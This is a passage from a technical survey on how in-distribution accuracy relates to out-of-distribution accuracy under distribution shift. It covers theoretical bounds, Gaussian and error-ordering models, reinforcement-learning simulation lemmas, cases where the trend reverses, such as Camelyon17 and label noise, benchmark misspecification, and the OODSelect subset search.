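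Total variation has two drawbacks: nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and it counts differences that have no effect on the classifiers in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore use a distance that considers only the inputs on which two classifiers from a chosen class disagree. Researchers can estimate it from unlabeled data, such as the emails of a new user who is about to receive an existing spam filter. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

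error<sub>OOD</sub> ≤ error<sub>ID</sub> + ½ *d*<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on the two distributions. If the new user has a different idea of what counts as spam, λ is large and a low ID error does not guarantee a low OOD error.

These bounds are compatible with a linear trend but give no reason to expect one. ImageNet models lost up to 14 points on the rebuilt test set, so any valid distance for that pair is at least 0.14. For a model with 76% ID accuracy, the bound therefore allows any OOD accuracy from 62% to 90%. A model with 80% ID accuracy could do better or worse than that model OOD. The observed line fits inside this band, but so would scattered points with no trend. The bound is precise only when the distance is close to zero, and it then predicts that accuracy hardly changes. Miller and colleagues point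 out that the accuracy of actual models changes a lot, but predictably.

For deep networks, such bounds are usually too loose to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) offer a tighter one in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on ID data and disagree with it on unlabeled OOD data. If the critic still disagrees with the model only slightly more on OOD data than on ID data, the model's error is probably only slightly higher there too. This assumes that the model's error rises no more from ID to OOD data than its disagreement with the critic does. In their experiments the bound held in almost every case, including for accuracy drops as large as 70%. The bound can help someone decide whether to release a model, but it can't show which of two models is better, because the one with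 the higher bound may have the lower error.

### A Gaussian model that produces a line

To show how a line can arise, Miller and colleagues analyze an artificial problem with two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each example is a vector *x* of *d* numbers, equal to its class mean (μ for class +1, −μ for class −1) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀ*x*.

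The classifier is right when *y*·θᵀ*x* is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive is Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)), and the probit transform removes the Φ:

Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>ID</sub>) = θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)

The probit of accuracy is thus a signal-to-noise ratio, equal to the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

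Now the distribution shifts. The class mean becomes μ′ = αμ + βΔ, where α rescales the old mean and β is the size of a step in a random direction Δ, a vector of length 1. The noise becomes σ′ = γσ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>ID</sub>) + (β/(γσ)) · *u*ᵀΔ

where *u* = θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of the classifier's weights. The slope α/γ is the same for every linear classifier. A classifier can leave the line only through *u*ᵀΔ, the overlap between its own direction and the direction of the shift.

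In high dimensions this overlap is almost always tiny. The squares of Δ's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√*d*, and the overlap with any fixed direction behaves like one coordinate. The probability that it exceeds *z* in size is at most 2e<sup>−*dz*²/2</sup>. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for *z* gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

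|Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>ID</sub>)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*)

If β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), the right-hand side is 0.5 · √(7.38/*d*), which is about 0.004 probit units for *d* = 100,000 and 0.14 for *d* = 100. With α = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 81.5%. With 100,000 dimensions, the true OOD accuracy is within about 0.1 percentage points of the prediction, while with 100 dimensions it could be anywhere from 78% to 85%. Testing 1,000 classifiers at once raises the bound at 100,000 dimensions only to 0.007 probit units.

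A smaller σ weakens the guarantee. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions but a σ of about 0.03, which brings the bound back up to 0.14. The linear classifiers still lay close to the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, which the proof doesn't cover.

The theorem doesn't exactly reproduce the lines found in real data, because its line has no intercept. A classifier with 50% accuracy in distribution keeps 50% accuracy under the shift, and the drop in probit accuracy is proportional to ID probit accuracy. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, weak and strong classifiers had nearly the same probit drop. An earlier model by Recht and colleagues allows a constant drop. It assigns each classifier a skill and each image a hardness drawn from a normal distribution. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − hardness), then making all images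 harder by the same amount lowers every classifier's probit accuracy by the same amount. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what "hardness" corresponds to in actual images. Neither the theorem nor the hardness model lets a developer predict which real shifts will produce a line.

### Where the Gaussian argument fails

The proof requires Δ to be independent of θ. An adversary who knows the classifier can point Δ against its weights, so that the overlap is no longer small. In the simulation, Miller and colleagues replaced the random direction with a vector of length only 0.03 that pointed against one classifier. A random overlap in 100,000 dimensions is typically about 0.003, so the targeted one was ten times larger. It lowered that classifier's accuracy by almost half a probit unit, and the linear trend no longer held. Adversarial examples have the same effect on real networks.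 Under a standard attack on CIFAR-10, ordinary networks are 0% to 10% accurate, whereas one trained to resist the attack was about 65% accurate, and 91% accurate on unaltered images. Spammers also tailor the shift to the model when they reword their messages until a filter lets them through.

Pretraining data can break the independence in a way that improves OOD performance. Miller and colleagues simulated pretraining by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution, whose mean was close to that of the shifted distribution. The resulting classifiers did better OOD and worse ID. Classifiers trained with the same amount of extra data fell roughly on their own line, much as the pretrained wildlife classifiers did, though the theorem no longer guarantees a line.

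The argument also assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The ID probit accuracy becomes θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ). If a shift adds independent noise of variance τ² to every coordinate, then

Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>ID</sub>) / Φ⁻¹(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) = √(1 + τ²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ)

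The right-hand side depends on θ, so classifiers no longer share a slope. In one simulation, 490 coordinates had a noise variance of 1/2 and ten had a noise variance of 1/200, and the shift added 1/8 to each variance. For a classifier that uses only the 490 noisier coordinates, the noise variance grows by a quarter and probit accuracy falls by about 11%. For one that uses only the ten low-noise coordinates, the variance grows 26-fold and probit accuracy falls by 80%. Training on ID data favors classifiers that rely on the low-noise coordinates, so strong regularization, which limits the length of θ, improved OOD accuracy in this simulation. If the shift multiplies all of Σ by one constant, the ratio is again the same for every classifier, and the classifiers fall on a line again.

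Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images by evaluating a collection of CIFAR-10 models on test images with one of two kinds of noise added. With isotropic noise, which is independent and equally strong in every pixel, R² was 0.44. With noise of similar magnitude that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.93. Natural images vary mostly in broad patches of light and color and very little from one pixel to the next, so isotropic noise is strongest, relative to the images' own variation, where the images vary least. This is the best evidence for the Gaussian account, since changing the property identified by the theory had the predicted effect. But the account doesn't explain why artificial fog, which also changes the images in ways that no simple rescaling describes, gives an even better line. Factors other than input covariance also matter. *Accuracy on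 the wrong line* (2024) traces other failures to label noise and nuisance features.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the models' errors and assume nothing about the shape of the data. They call a set of models ordered if each model correctly classifies every example that a less accurate one does. They measure how close real models come to this with the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate of two models is right on an example and the more accurate one is wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent mistakes, this probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Among 66 ImageNet models, it never reached 0.09, and it was below 0.05 for 76% of pairs.

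Take three ordered models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. They divide the images into four groups:

| Models that are right | Share of ID images | Share of OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 50% |
| Only the two better ones | 10% | 40% |
| Only the best | 10% | 0% |
| None | 20% | 10% |

Mania and Sra constructed the OOD column as an example to show that ordering alone is not enough to put models on a line. The OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. The three points would be on a line if the two groups in the middle of the table had grown or shrunk by the same factor. A second condition therefore limits how much the shift can change the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers among any three models. Every pattern with probability p on ImageNet had a probability between 0.69p − 0.005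 and 1.38p + 0.008 on the rebuilt test set.

A limited shift does not guarantee that models fall near a line unless their errors are also similar. With the same limits but independent errors, models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can have OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model last. If the models are ordered, the middle one can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If they are only nearly ordered, with dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, some line passes within 4.2 points of all three.

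If one of two perfectly ordered models leads by more than about three points ID, the ImageNet values guarantee that it stays ahead after the shift. The theory gives no such guarantee for smaller leads, which many choices between models involve. It also doesn't fully explain why the line fits so well. After the probit transform, no ImageNet model was more than about one point off the line. Mania and Sra suggest that this may be partly luck, because two straight segments fitted to the raw accuracies do almost as well.

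They leave open why models make similar mistakes. Shared training data and architecture are obvious candidates. Later studies show that the similarity extends to language models and increases with accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% on one leaderboard's questions and 60% on another's, at least about double what the study's baselines predict. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as capability rises, after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. Harder questions explained little of this increase, and switching to a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.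 Neither study measured dominance probabilities, but both make it more plausible that strong models are close to ordered. They provide no evidence on whether a particular shift is small enough.

### When one number is enough

A developer who only wants to pick the better model needs a monotonic relation, in which OOD error always rises with ID error, but not a straight line. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a relation in a class of linear models. The true label is the sign of *w*ᵀ*x*, where *w* is an unknown weight vector and the features *x* have a normal distribution whose spread changes under the shift. Training minimizes a convex loss plus a ridge penalty proportional to the squared length of the learned weights.

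When both the number of features and the number of training examples are very large, the learned weights take a simple form. They equal *s* times the true vector *w* plus *t* times random noise. The amount of data, the label noise, the strength of the penalty and the choice of training loss affect the result only through *s* and *t*. The classification error depends only on the angle between the learned and true weights, and so only on the ratio *t*/*s*. Since a single number fixes both the ID error *R*<sub>ID</sub> and the OOD error *R*<sub>OOD</sub>, each determines the other. If the test data vary only along directions that also varied in training, the relation is

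tan(π*R*<sub>OOD</sub>) = √*r* · tan(π*R*<sub>ID</sub>)

Here *r* compares how much the shift stretches an average feature direction with how much it stretches the true vector *w*. When *r* is above 1, the noise in the learned weights grows relative to the signal, and the task becomes harder. With *r* = 4, an ID error of 5% becomes 9.8% and an error of 10% becomes 18.3%. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a line with slope 1 and an intercept. LeJeune and colleagues show that the resulting scale is very similar in shape to the probit. This line is closer to the constant drop on CIFAR-10 than Miller and colleagues' theorem is.

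Some OOD error is unavoidable if the test data also vary along directions that were absent from training. For example, if the test data vary along six equally important directions and only five of them varied in training, a classifier with no ID error would still be wrong on 13% of OOD examples. Models keep the same ranking, but their OOD accuracy is much lower than their ID accuracy.

Changing the task, the penalty or the test score can break the relation. For regression with squared error, *s* and *t* matter separately, and a monotonic relation exists only if *r* = 1. The same is true for classifiers when the ridge penalty is replaced with one on the absolute size of the weights. The logistic and hinge losses, two common training objectives, depend on the length of the learned weight vector as well as its angle. When LeJeune and colleagues used these losses as test scores, the relation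 was no longer monotonic, even in a setting where the relation between error rates was. They advise choosing classifiers by error rate instead of validation loss.

### What remains open for deep networks

LeJeune and colleagues assume fixed features in all their results, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. They tried the theory on seven networks trained to tell even from odd digits on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested on digits from old Swedish church records. A separate curve for each network fitted well except for ResNet50, but this is a fairly weak test because they chose two parameters per curve to match a handful of checkpoints. Several networks also became worse on the church records at around 90% accuracy on MNIST, which LeJeune and colleagues attribute to features changing during training.

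Their theory predicts a different curve for each set of features. But on CIFAR-10, deep networks, kernel machines and nearest-neighbor classifiers all fall on one line, even though they represent images in very different ways. Mania and Sra's account is compatible with this result, but it assumes the models are similar without explaining why. The Gaussian theorem covers only linear classifiers. None of these theories derives the shared line from how deep networks learn.

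The theories also assume that the task stays the same. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares networks under two kinds of shift. When the images had blur or noise but the classes were unchanged, ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, though not always a reliable one. When the test used new classes, with a new linear classifier on top of the network's features, networks with similar ID accuracy differed drastically in OOD accuracy, and geometric properties of their features on ID data predicted it much better than ID accuracy did.

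### What remains open for agents

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the distance bound, the simulation lemma. It compares the value of one policy in two Markov decision processes, where value means expected return with each reward multiplied by a discount factor *g* < 1 for every step of delay. For rewards between 0 and 1, the original lemma, as *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) states it, is

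|*V* − *V*′| ≤ ε<sub>R</sub>/(1 − *g*) + *g*ε<sub>T</sub> / (2(1 − *g*)²)

Here ε<sub>R</sub> is the largest change in reward, and ε<sub>T</sub> is the largest total change in the probabilities of the next state. With *g* = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If rewards stay the same and ε<sub>T</sub> is only 0.01, the bound still allows the value to change by up to 49.5.

Small changes can do this much damage. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and after the shift it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a pit where it earns nothing more. Here ε<sub>T</sub> = 0.01, and the agent's value falls from 100 to about 67. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that the dependence on the time horizon is inherent in such bounds, so a better proof would not remove it.

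An agent's actions determine which states it reaches, whereas a classifier's predictions don't affect which images it is tested on. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) therefore averages the change in the environment over the states that the policy visits. If the shift adds a pit at the edge, an agent that keeps well away from the edge never falls in and loses no return. On held-out levels without the pit, it may have had the same return as an agent that runs along the edge. The same shift is thus large for one agent and zero for the other, and their ID returns don't reveal this difference.

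Mania and Sra's argument applies more easily to agents, because it uses only whether each model succeeds on each item. A CoinRun agent either reaches the coin on a level or fails, so researchers could compute dominance probabilities over levels as they do over images. But their evidence comes from image classifiers, and agents may resemble one another less than classifiers do. Two classifiers trained on ImageNet learn from the same photographs, while two agents trained on the same 500 levels each learn from the experience their own actions produced.

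## Shifts where better in-distribution accuracy does not help or does harm

### Equal scores at home, unequal scores in a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. A classifier has to tell tumor from normal tissue, and the OOD test uses images from a hospital left out of training. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. A developer could not use ID accuracy to choose among these models.

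Differences in network design may cause the scatter, but it also appears among networks of the same design. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) compared ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. The networks had similar ID accuracy but differed in OOD accuracy. The usual explanation is underspecification, meaning that several features separate tumor from normal tissue in the training hospitals, not all of them work elsewhere, and the training data doesn't determine which ones a network will use. Teney and colleagues cite a similar case in language. Copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but varied widely on HANS, which tests the same skill on examples where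 common shortcuts fail.

The choice of models also affects how strongly ID and OOD accuracy correlate. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained 944 models on Camelyon17 and tested them on two new hospitals. After the probit transform, the Pearson correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.99 for one hospital and 0.80 for the other, but the rank correlations were only 0.81 and 0.48. These models varied much more in design and training than Teney and colleagues' did, and a few very weak models can raise a Pearson correlation a lot. The two findings are therefore compatible, since ID accuracy can separate a poor tumor classifier from a decent one and still be of little use for choosing among the decent ones.

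The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also disappear when a shift is too severe for any model to handle. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found some shifts like this in a large comparison of fine-tuned image networks, where no model did well on the OOD data, whatever its ID accuracy. In their plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, they saw rising lines, vertical lines like Camelyon17's, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but no case in which models with higher ID accuracy did worse under the shift.

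### A falling trend on the same images

Teney and colleagues did find such cases, the first on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of the ten DenseNet networks, a linear classifier, from ten random starting points for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, and these differences came mainly from the number of epochs. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, though, and the pattern was clearer for some networks than for others.

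To get a wider range, they also trained classifiers that were forced to use different features. They trained 24 copies of the last layer side by side and added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>classification</sub> + λ · Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>i<j</sub> ∇*g*<sub>i</sub>(*h*) · ∇*g*<sub>j</sub>(*h*)

Here *h* is the list of features that the frozen network computes from image *x*, and *g*<sub>i</sub>(*h*) is the score that copy *i* gives to its preferred class. The gradient ∇*g*<sub>i</sub> shows how strongly that score depends on each feature. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the weights for that class. The product of two gradients is large when two copies use the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes the copies to use features differently. With λ = 10, the 24,000 resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies. Many had lower ID accuracy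 and higher OOD accuracy than any normally trained version of the same network. In the plots, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a peak, then falls.

Earlier studies could easily miss this. Suppose two networks each gain one percentage point of ID accuracy and lose two of OOD accuracy during training. One goes from 96% ID and 90% OOD to 97% and 88%, and the other goes from 96% and 75% to 97% and 73%. Someone who plots only the final versions sees two points at 97% ID accuracy, one far above the other, and concludes that there is no relation. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained normally for ten epochs in their own data and plotted all ten networks together, they got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

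Saving only the version with the best ID score from each training run has a similar effect, because it discards the versions that would show the decline. Testing many architectures doesn't reliably fix this, since different architectures often learn similar solutions.

Teney and colleagues then trained models on five more datasets with standard methods, using ten seeds per method and measuring accuracy after every epoch. On four of the datasets, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, though the trend was clearer on some than on others. Two of the clearest cases were WildTime-arXiv, a set of scientific papers from different periods, and waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On both, the epoch with the highest ID accuracy was not the one with the highest OOD accuracy, and methods with better ID accuracy tended to have worse OOD accuracy.

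Teney and colleagues also found falling trends in other researchers' published results, including three tests of the sentence task used in MNLI. Question-answering results from the same researchers, on milder shifts, showed a rising trend. This fits the idea that the direction depends on how severely a shift disrupts the features models rely on. The evidence establishes that falling trends occur in commonly used data, but not how often, because Teney and colleagues deliberately searched for them, partly with models that few developers would train.

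### How wrong labels can reverse the relation

Errors in the training labels can make OOD accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* demonstrates this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones. The researchers flip some of the labels at random, then color each digit so that its color tends to match its label, even when the label is wrong. The OOD test has correct labels and a weaker link between label and color.

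A version with two features and invented numbers shows why label errors matter. Suppose that shape always reveals the true class. In the ID data, color agrees with the recorded label on 90% of images. In the OOD data, color agrees with the true class on 60%. Models differ in how often they go by color instead of shape:

| Share of images judged by color | ID accuracy, all labels correct | ID accuracy, 25% of labels wrong | OOD accuracy |
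|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 82.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

When the labels are correct, using color lowers both ID and OOD accuracy, so the model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy. When 25% of the labels are wrong, a model that goes by shape is marked wrong on every mislabeled image. Color carries information about the labeling errors, so a model that uses it gains ID accuracy but loses OOD accuracy. In this example, the relation reverses once more than 10% of labels are wrong, because color then predicts the recorded label better than shape does. It would still reverse if a random 25% of the OOD labels were also wrong, since a model that used color would then have an OOD accuracy of 55%, compared with 75% for one that used shape.

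The experiments show the same reversal. Among small neural networks that fitted their Colored MNIST training data perfectly, ID and OOD accuracy were positively related when there was little label noise and negatively related when there was a lot. *Accuracy on the wrong line* also reports results for more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the type of site correlated with the region of the world. Without label noise, the relation was positive. With a noise probability of 0.5, it was negative among networks that had reached 100% accuracy on the noisy training labels. It was weaker but still positive among networks that early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size had kept from reaching 100%. The spurious correlation alone therefore did not reverse the trend in these experiments. Both datasets have artificial correlations, and a noise probability of 0.5 is high,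 so the results show that the reversal is possible but not that it is common.

The two-feature table leaves out memorization, which the satellite results suggest is important. To fit a wrong label, a network must find something that sets that image apart from correctly labeled ones. The features that determine the true class (the signal features) can't do this, so the network has to use features that are irrelevant to the task, called nuisance features. The paper's theorem describes what happens to a linear classifier that has come to depend on them. It assumes that the true label depends only on signal features and that the shift changes only nuisance features. It then puts three conditions on the classifier, which gives weight *w*<sub>i</sub> to nuisance feature *i* and uses *k* such features in all:

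- Each of these weights has a size between τ and *M*, so none of them is negligible.
- The average shift ν pushes against the weights: −Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>ν<sub>i</sub> / Σ|*w*<sub>i</sub>| is at least γ, a positive number.
- For inputs that the classifier labels positive, the score is at most τγ*k*, so the push is large enough to overturn it.

If *C* is the highest of those scores and σ measures how much the shift varies around its average, a positively labeled input changes to negative with a probability of at least 1 − e<sup>−Γ</sup>, where

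Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²)

Suppose a classifier uses 100 nuisance features with weights of size 0.1, and the shift moves each one by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, with σ = 1. The score then drops by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 on average. If the highest score before the shift was 3, Γ is 2 and each positively labeled input has at least an 86% chance of being classified as negative. With 200 such features and the same highest score, the chance is above 99.99%. With 50, the average drop is only 2.5, so the third condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

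When a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger training set can lower OOD accuracy because the model has more wrong labels to memorize and uses more nuisance features. In a simulation with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

The second condition is the most demanding. The paper defends it on the grounds that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly neutral toward the weights, and that a shift that spares positively labeled inputs will tend to harm negatively labeled ones. But if the shift's direction is unrelated to the weights, most of the pushes cancel, and their typical total grows with √*k* instead of *k*. Adding nuisance features then no longer increases Γ. Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model gives a straight line for the same reason. The theorem matters most when the shift pushes many memorized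 features in a harmful direction at once.

### Test sets without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular OOD test sets lack the kind of shift that would expose harmful spurious correlations. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to measure robustness to spurious correlations but its shift leaves them harmless. When OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy on these test sets, it therefore may not mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, though many researchers have read it that way.

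Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on these images but can miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated. If a researcher then tests the model at a second hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes, the test is OOD because the scanners and patients are new, but the model still scores well.

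What would a better test need? *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper on the same argument, states a sufficient condition: the correlations that are not causal must either reverse in the OOD data or become weak enough relative to the noise. A simple calculation shows how weak that is. Suppose one model scores each X-ray by the appearance of the lung, and another adds a score for the tube to the lung score. Each of the two scores averages +1 for collapsed lungs and −1 for healthy ones, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The lung model has an ID accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. The combined model has Φ(2/√2), or 92.1%. If the tube score averages +*m* and −*m* in the OOD data, the combined model's accuracy there is Φ((1 + *m*)/√2):

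| Strength *m* of the tube score in OOD data | Lung model, OOD accuracy | Combined model, OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.1% | 63.8% |

The combined model, which has the higher ID accuracy, stays ahead until the tube score has lost almost 60% of its strength. Extra noise can also make it fall behind, which happens with *m* still at 1 once the standard deviation of the tube score's noise exceeds √3, or about 1.73. Models that use the tube score will therefore do better on a test set in which the correlation weakens only a little.

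Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. They found that most of the datasets they checked from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, still show the trend. This would explain why ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the training data, often matches or beats methods designed to ignore spurious correlations. Avoiding a shortcut doesn't improve the score on a test where using it does no harm. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) investigates the same problem in question answering by comparing OOD scores with shortcuts previously documented by other researchers.

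The resulting recommendation is to prefer benchmarks with no linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and to look for real-world events that changed correlations, such as a pandemic. But the lack of a linear trend alone doesn't show that a benchmark is a good test of shortcuts. A harmful shift in spurious correlations removes the trend, but so do other things, including a shift so severe that every model fails. A benchmark that is a poor test of shortcuts may also be well suited to another purpose. If nearly all future patients with collapsed lungs will have chest tubes, a test set in which nearly all of them do gives the right forecast of average accuracy.

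### Subsets that reverse the trend

Even a test set with a strong rising line can contain many examples on which better ID models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find them. They begin with a table that records whether each model classified each OOD example correctly. They fix the size *S* of the subset they want, then search for the *S* examples that make the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the subset as low as possible. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust all the weights by gradient descent, minimizing

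corr(acc<sub>ID</sub>, acc<sub>subset</sub>) + λ(*S* − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

They applied this to seven OOD test sets, using 710 to 4,200 models for each. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset they list that has a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Correlation on all examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Pearson correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
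|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS: photos from another collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
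| Terra Incognita: wildlife photos from a new location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS: sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The subset OODSelect chose exceeds half of the test set only for the X-rays. For PACS, it is so small that it may not be meaningful. In Terra Incognita, the chosen examples include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out include centered bobcats in daylight, which look more like the training photos.

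On the selected subsets for hospital 5 and PACS, the Pearson correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive, although Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions. A minority of models with extreme scores probably accounts for the negative Pearson correlation. A developer who ranked the models in these subsets by ID accuracy would still do somewhat better than chance.

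### Would any search find such subsets?

One objection is that anyone who can choose test examples after seeing the results can produce almost any trend. With two models, this is nearly always true. Suppose their OOD accuracies are 70% and 80%, and the weaker model is right and the better one wrong on 5% of the examples. Then both are right on 65%, only the better one is right on 15%, and both are wrong on 15%. Removing the examples that only the better model gets right leaves 85% of the test set, on which the weaker model scores 82% and the better one 76%. The search can fail only if the models are perfectly ordered in Mania and Sra's sense, meaning that the better one is right wherever the weaker one is, and real models are not ordered this way.

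Searching for suitable examples is less likely to create a false trend across hundreds of models, especially among models not used in the search. In the study's most important control, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and computed the final correlations on the last 20%. If the search had merely exploited chance mistakes by particular models, the negative correlation should have disappeared in the last group. In a stricter version, no family of architectures appeared in both the search and the final test. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held.

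They also compared OODSelect with other ways of choosing examples. With subsets of 5,000 chest X-rays, OODSelect gave a correlation of −0.98, random selection gave 0.86, and choosing the X-rays that models most often got wrong gave −0.40. Across the datasets, the hardest examples usually gave correlations near zero, at least in small subsets, because nearly every model fails on them. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain most of the results. VLCS is an exception, since the 800 hardest photos gave −0.23 and OODSelect gave −0.33, a difference well within the margin of error. Choosing the images least similar to the training images, as measured by the image model CLIP, usually gave positive correlations.

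The controls make it unlikely that the search found only noise, but two reservations remain. The first is that a large subset may contain only a small share of examples on which better models do worse. The rest can be examples that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because adding these rescales all the raw accuracies in the same way and leaves their correlation unchanged. The 77% figure for X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of X-rays, or that they do much worse on the subset as a whole.

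The other reservation is that the final test uses new models but the same examples. To know which future patients belong to the harmful group, a developer would need a description that also works for new images. The X-ray subset differed from the full test set in the frequency of some pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs), the presence of medical devices, and patients' sex and race. For the other image sets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were not consistent or robust. They argue that this is to be expected because networks often use features that people can't perceive.

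Vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This suggests that the subsets reflect what models learn from a particular training set. But the datasets are public, so the vision-language models may have learned from some of the test images.

### What the line still describes

These results don't overturn the original finding, because Miller and colleagues measured average accuracy on whole test sets, and an average can rise while accuracy on part of the set falls. Many of their shifts were natural, such as later satellite images and new photographs of the same kinds of object, and nobody picked the examples based on the models' mistakes. The average matters to someone who expects the same mix of cases in use, and the line predicts it well.

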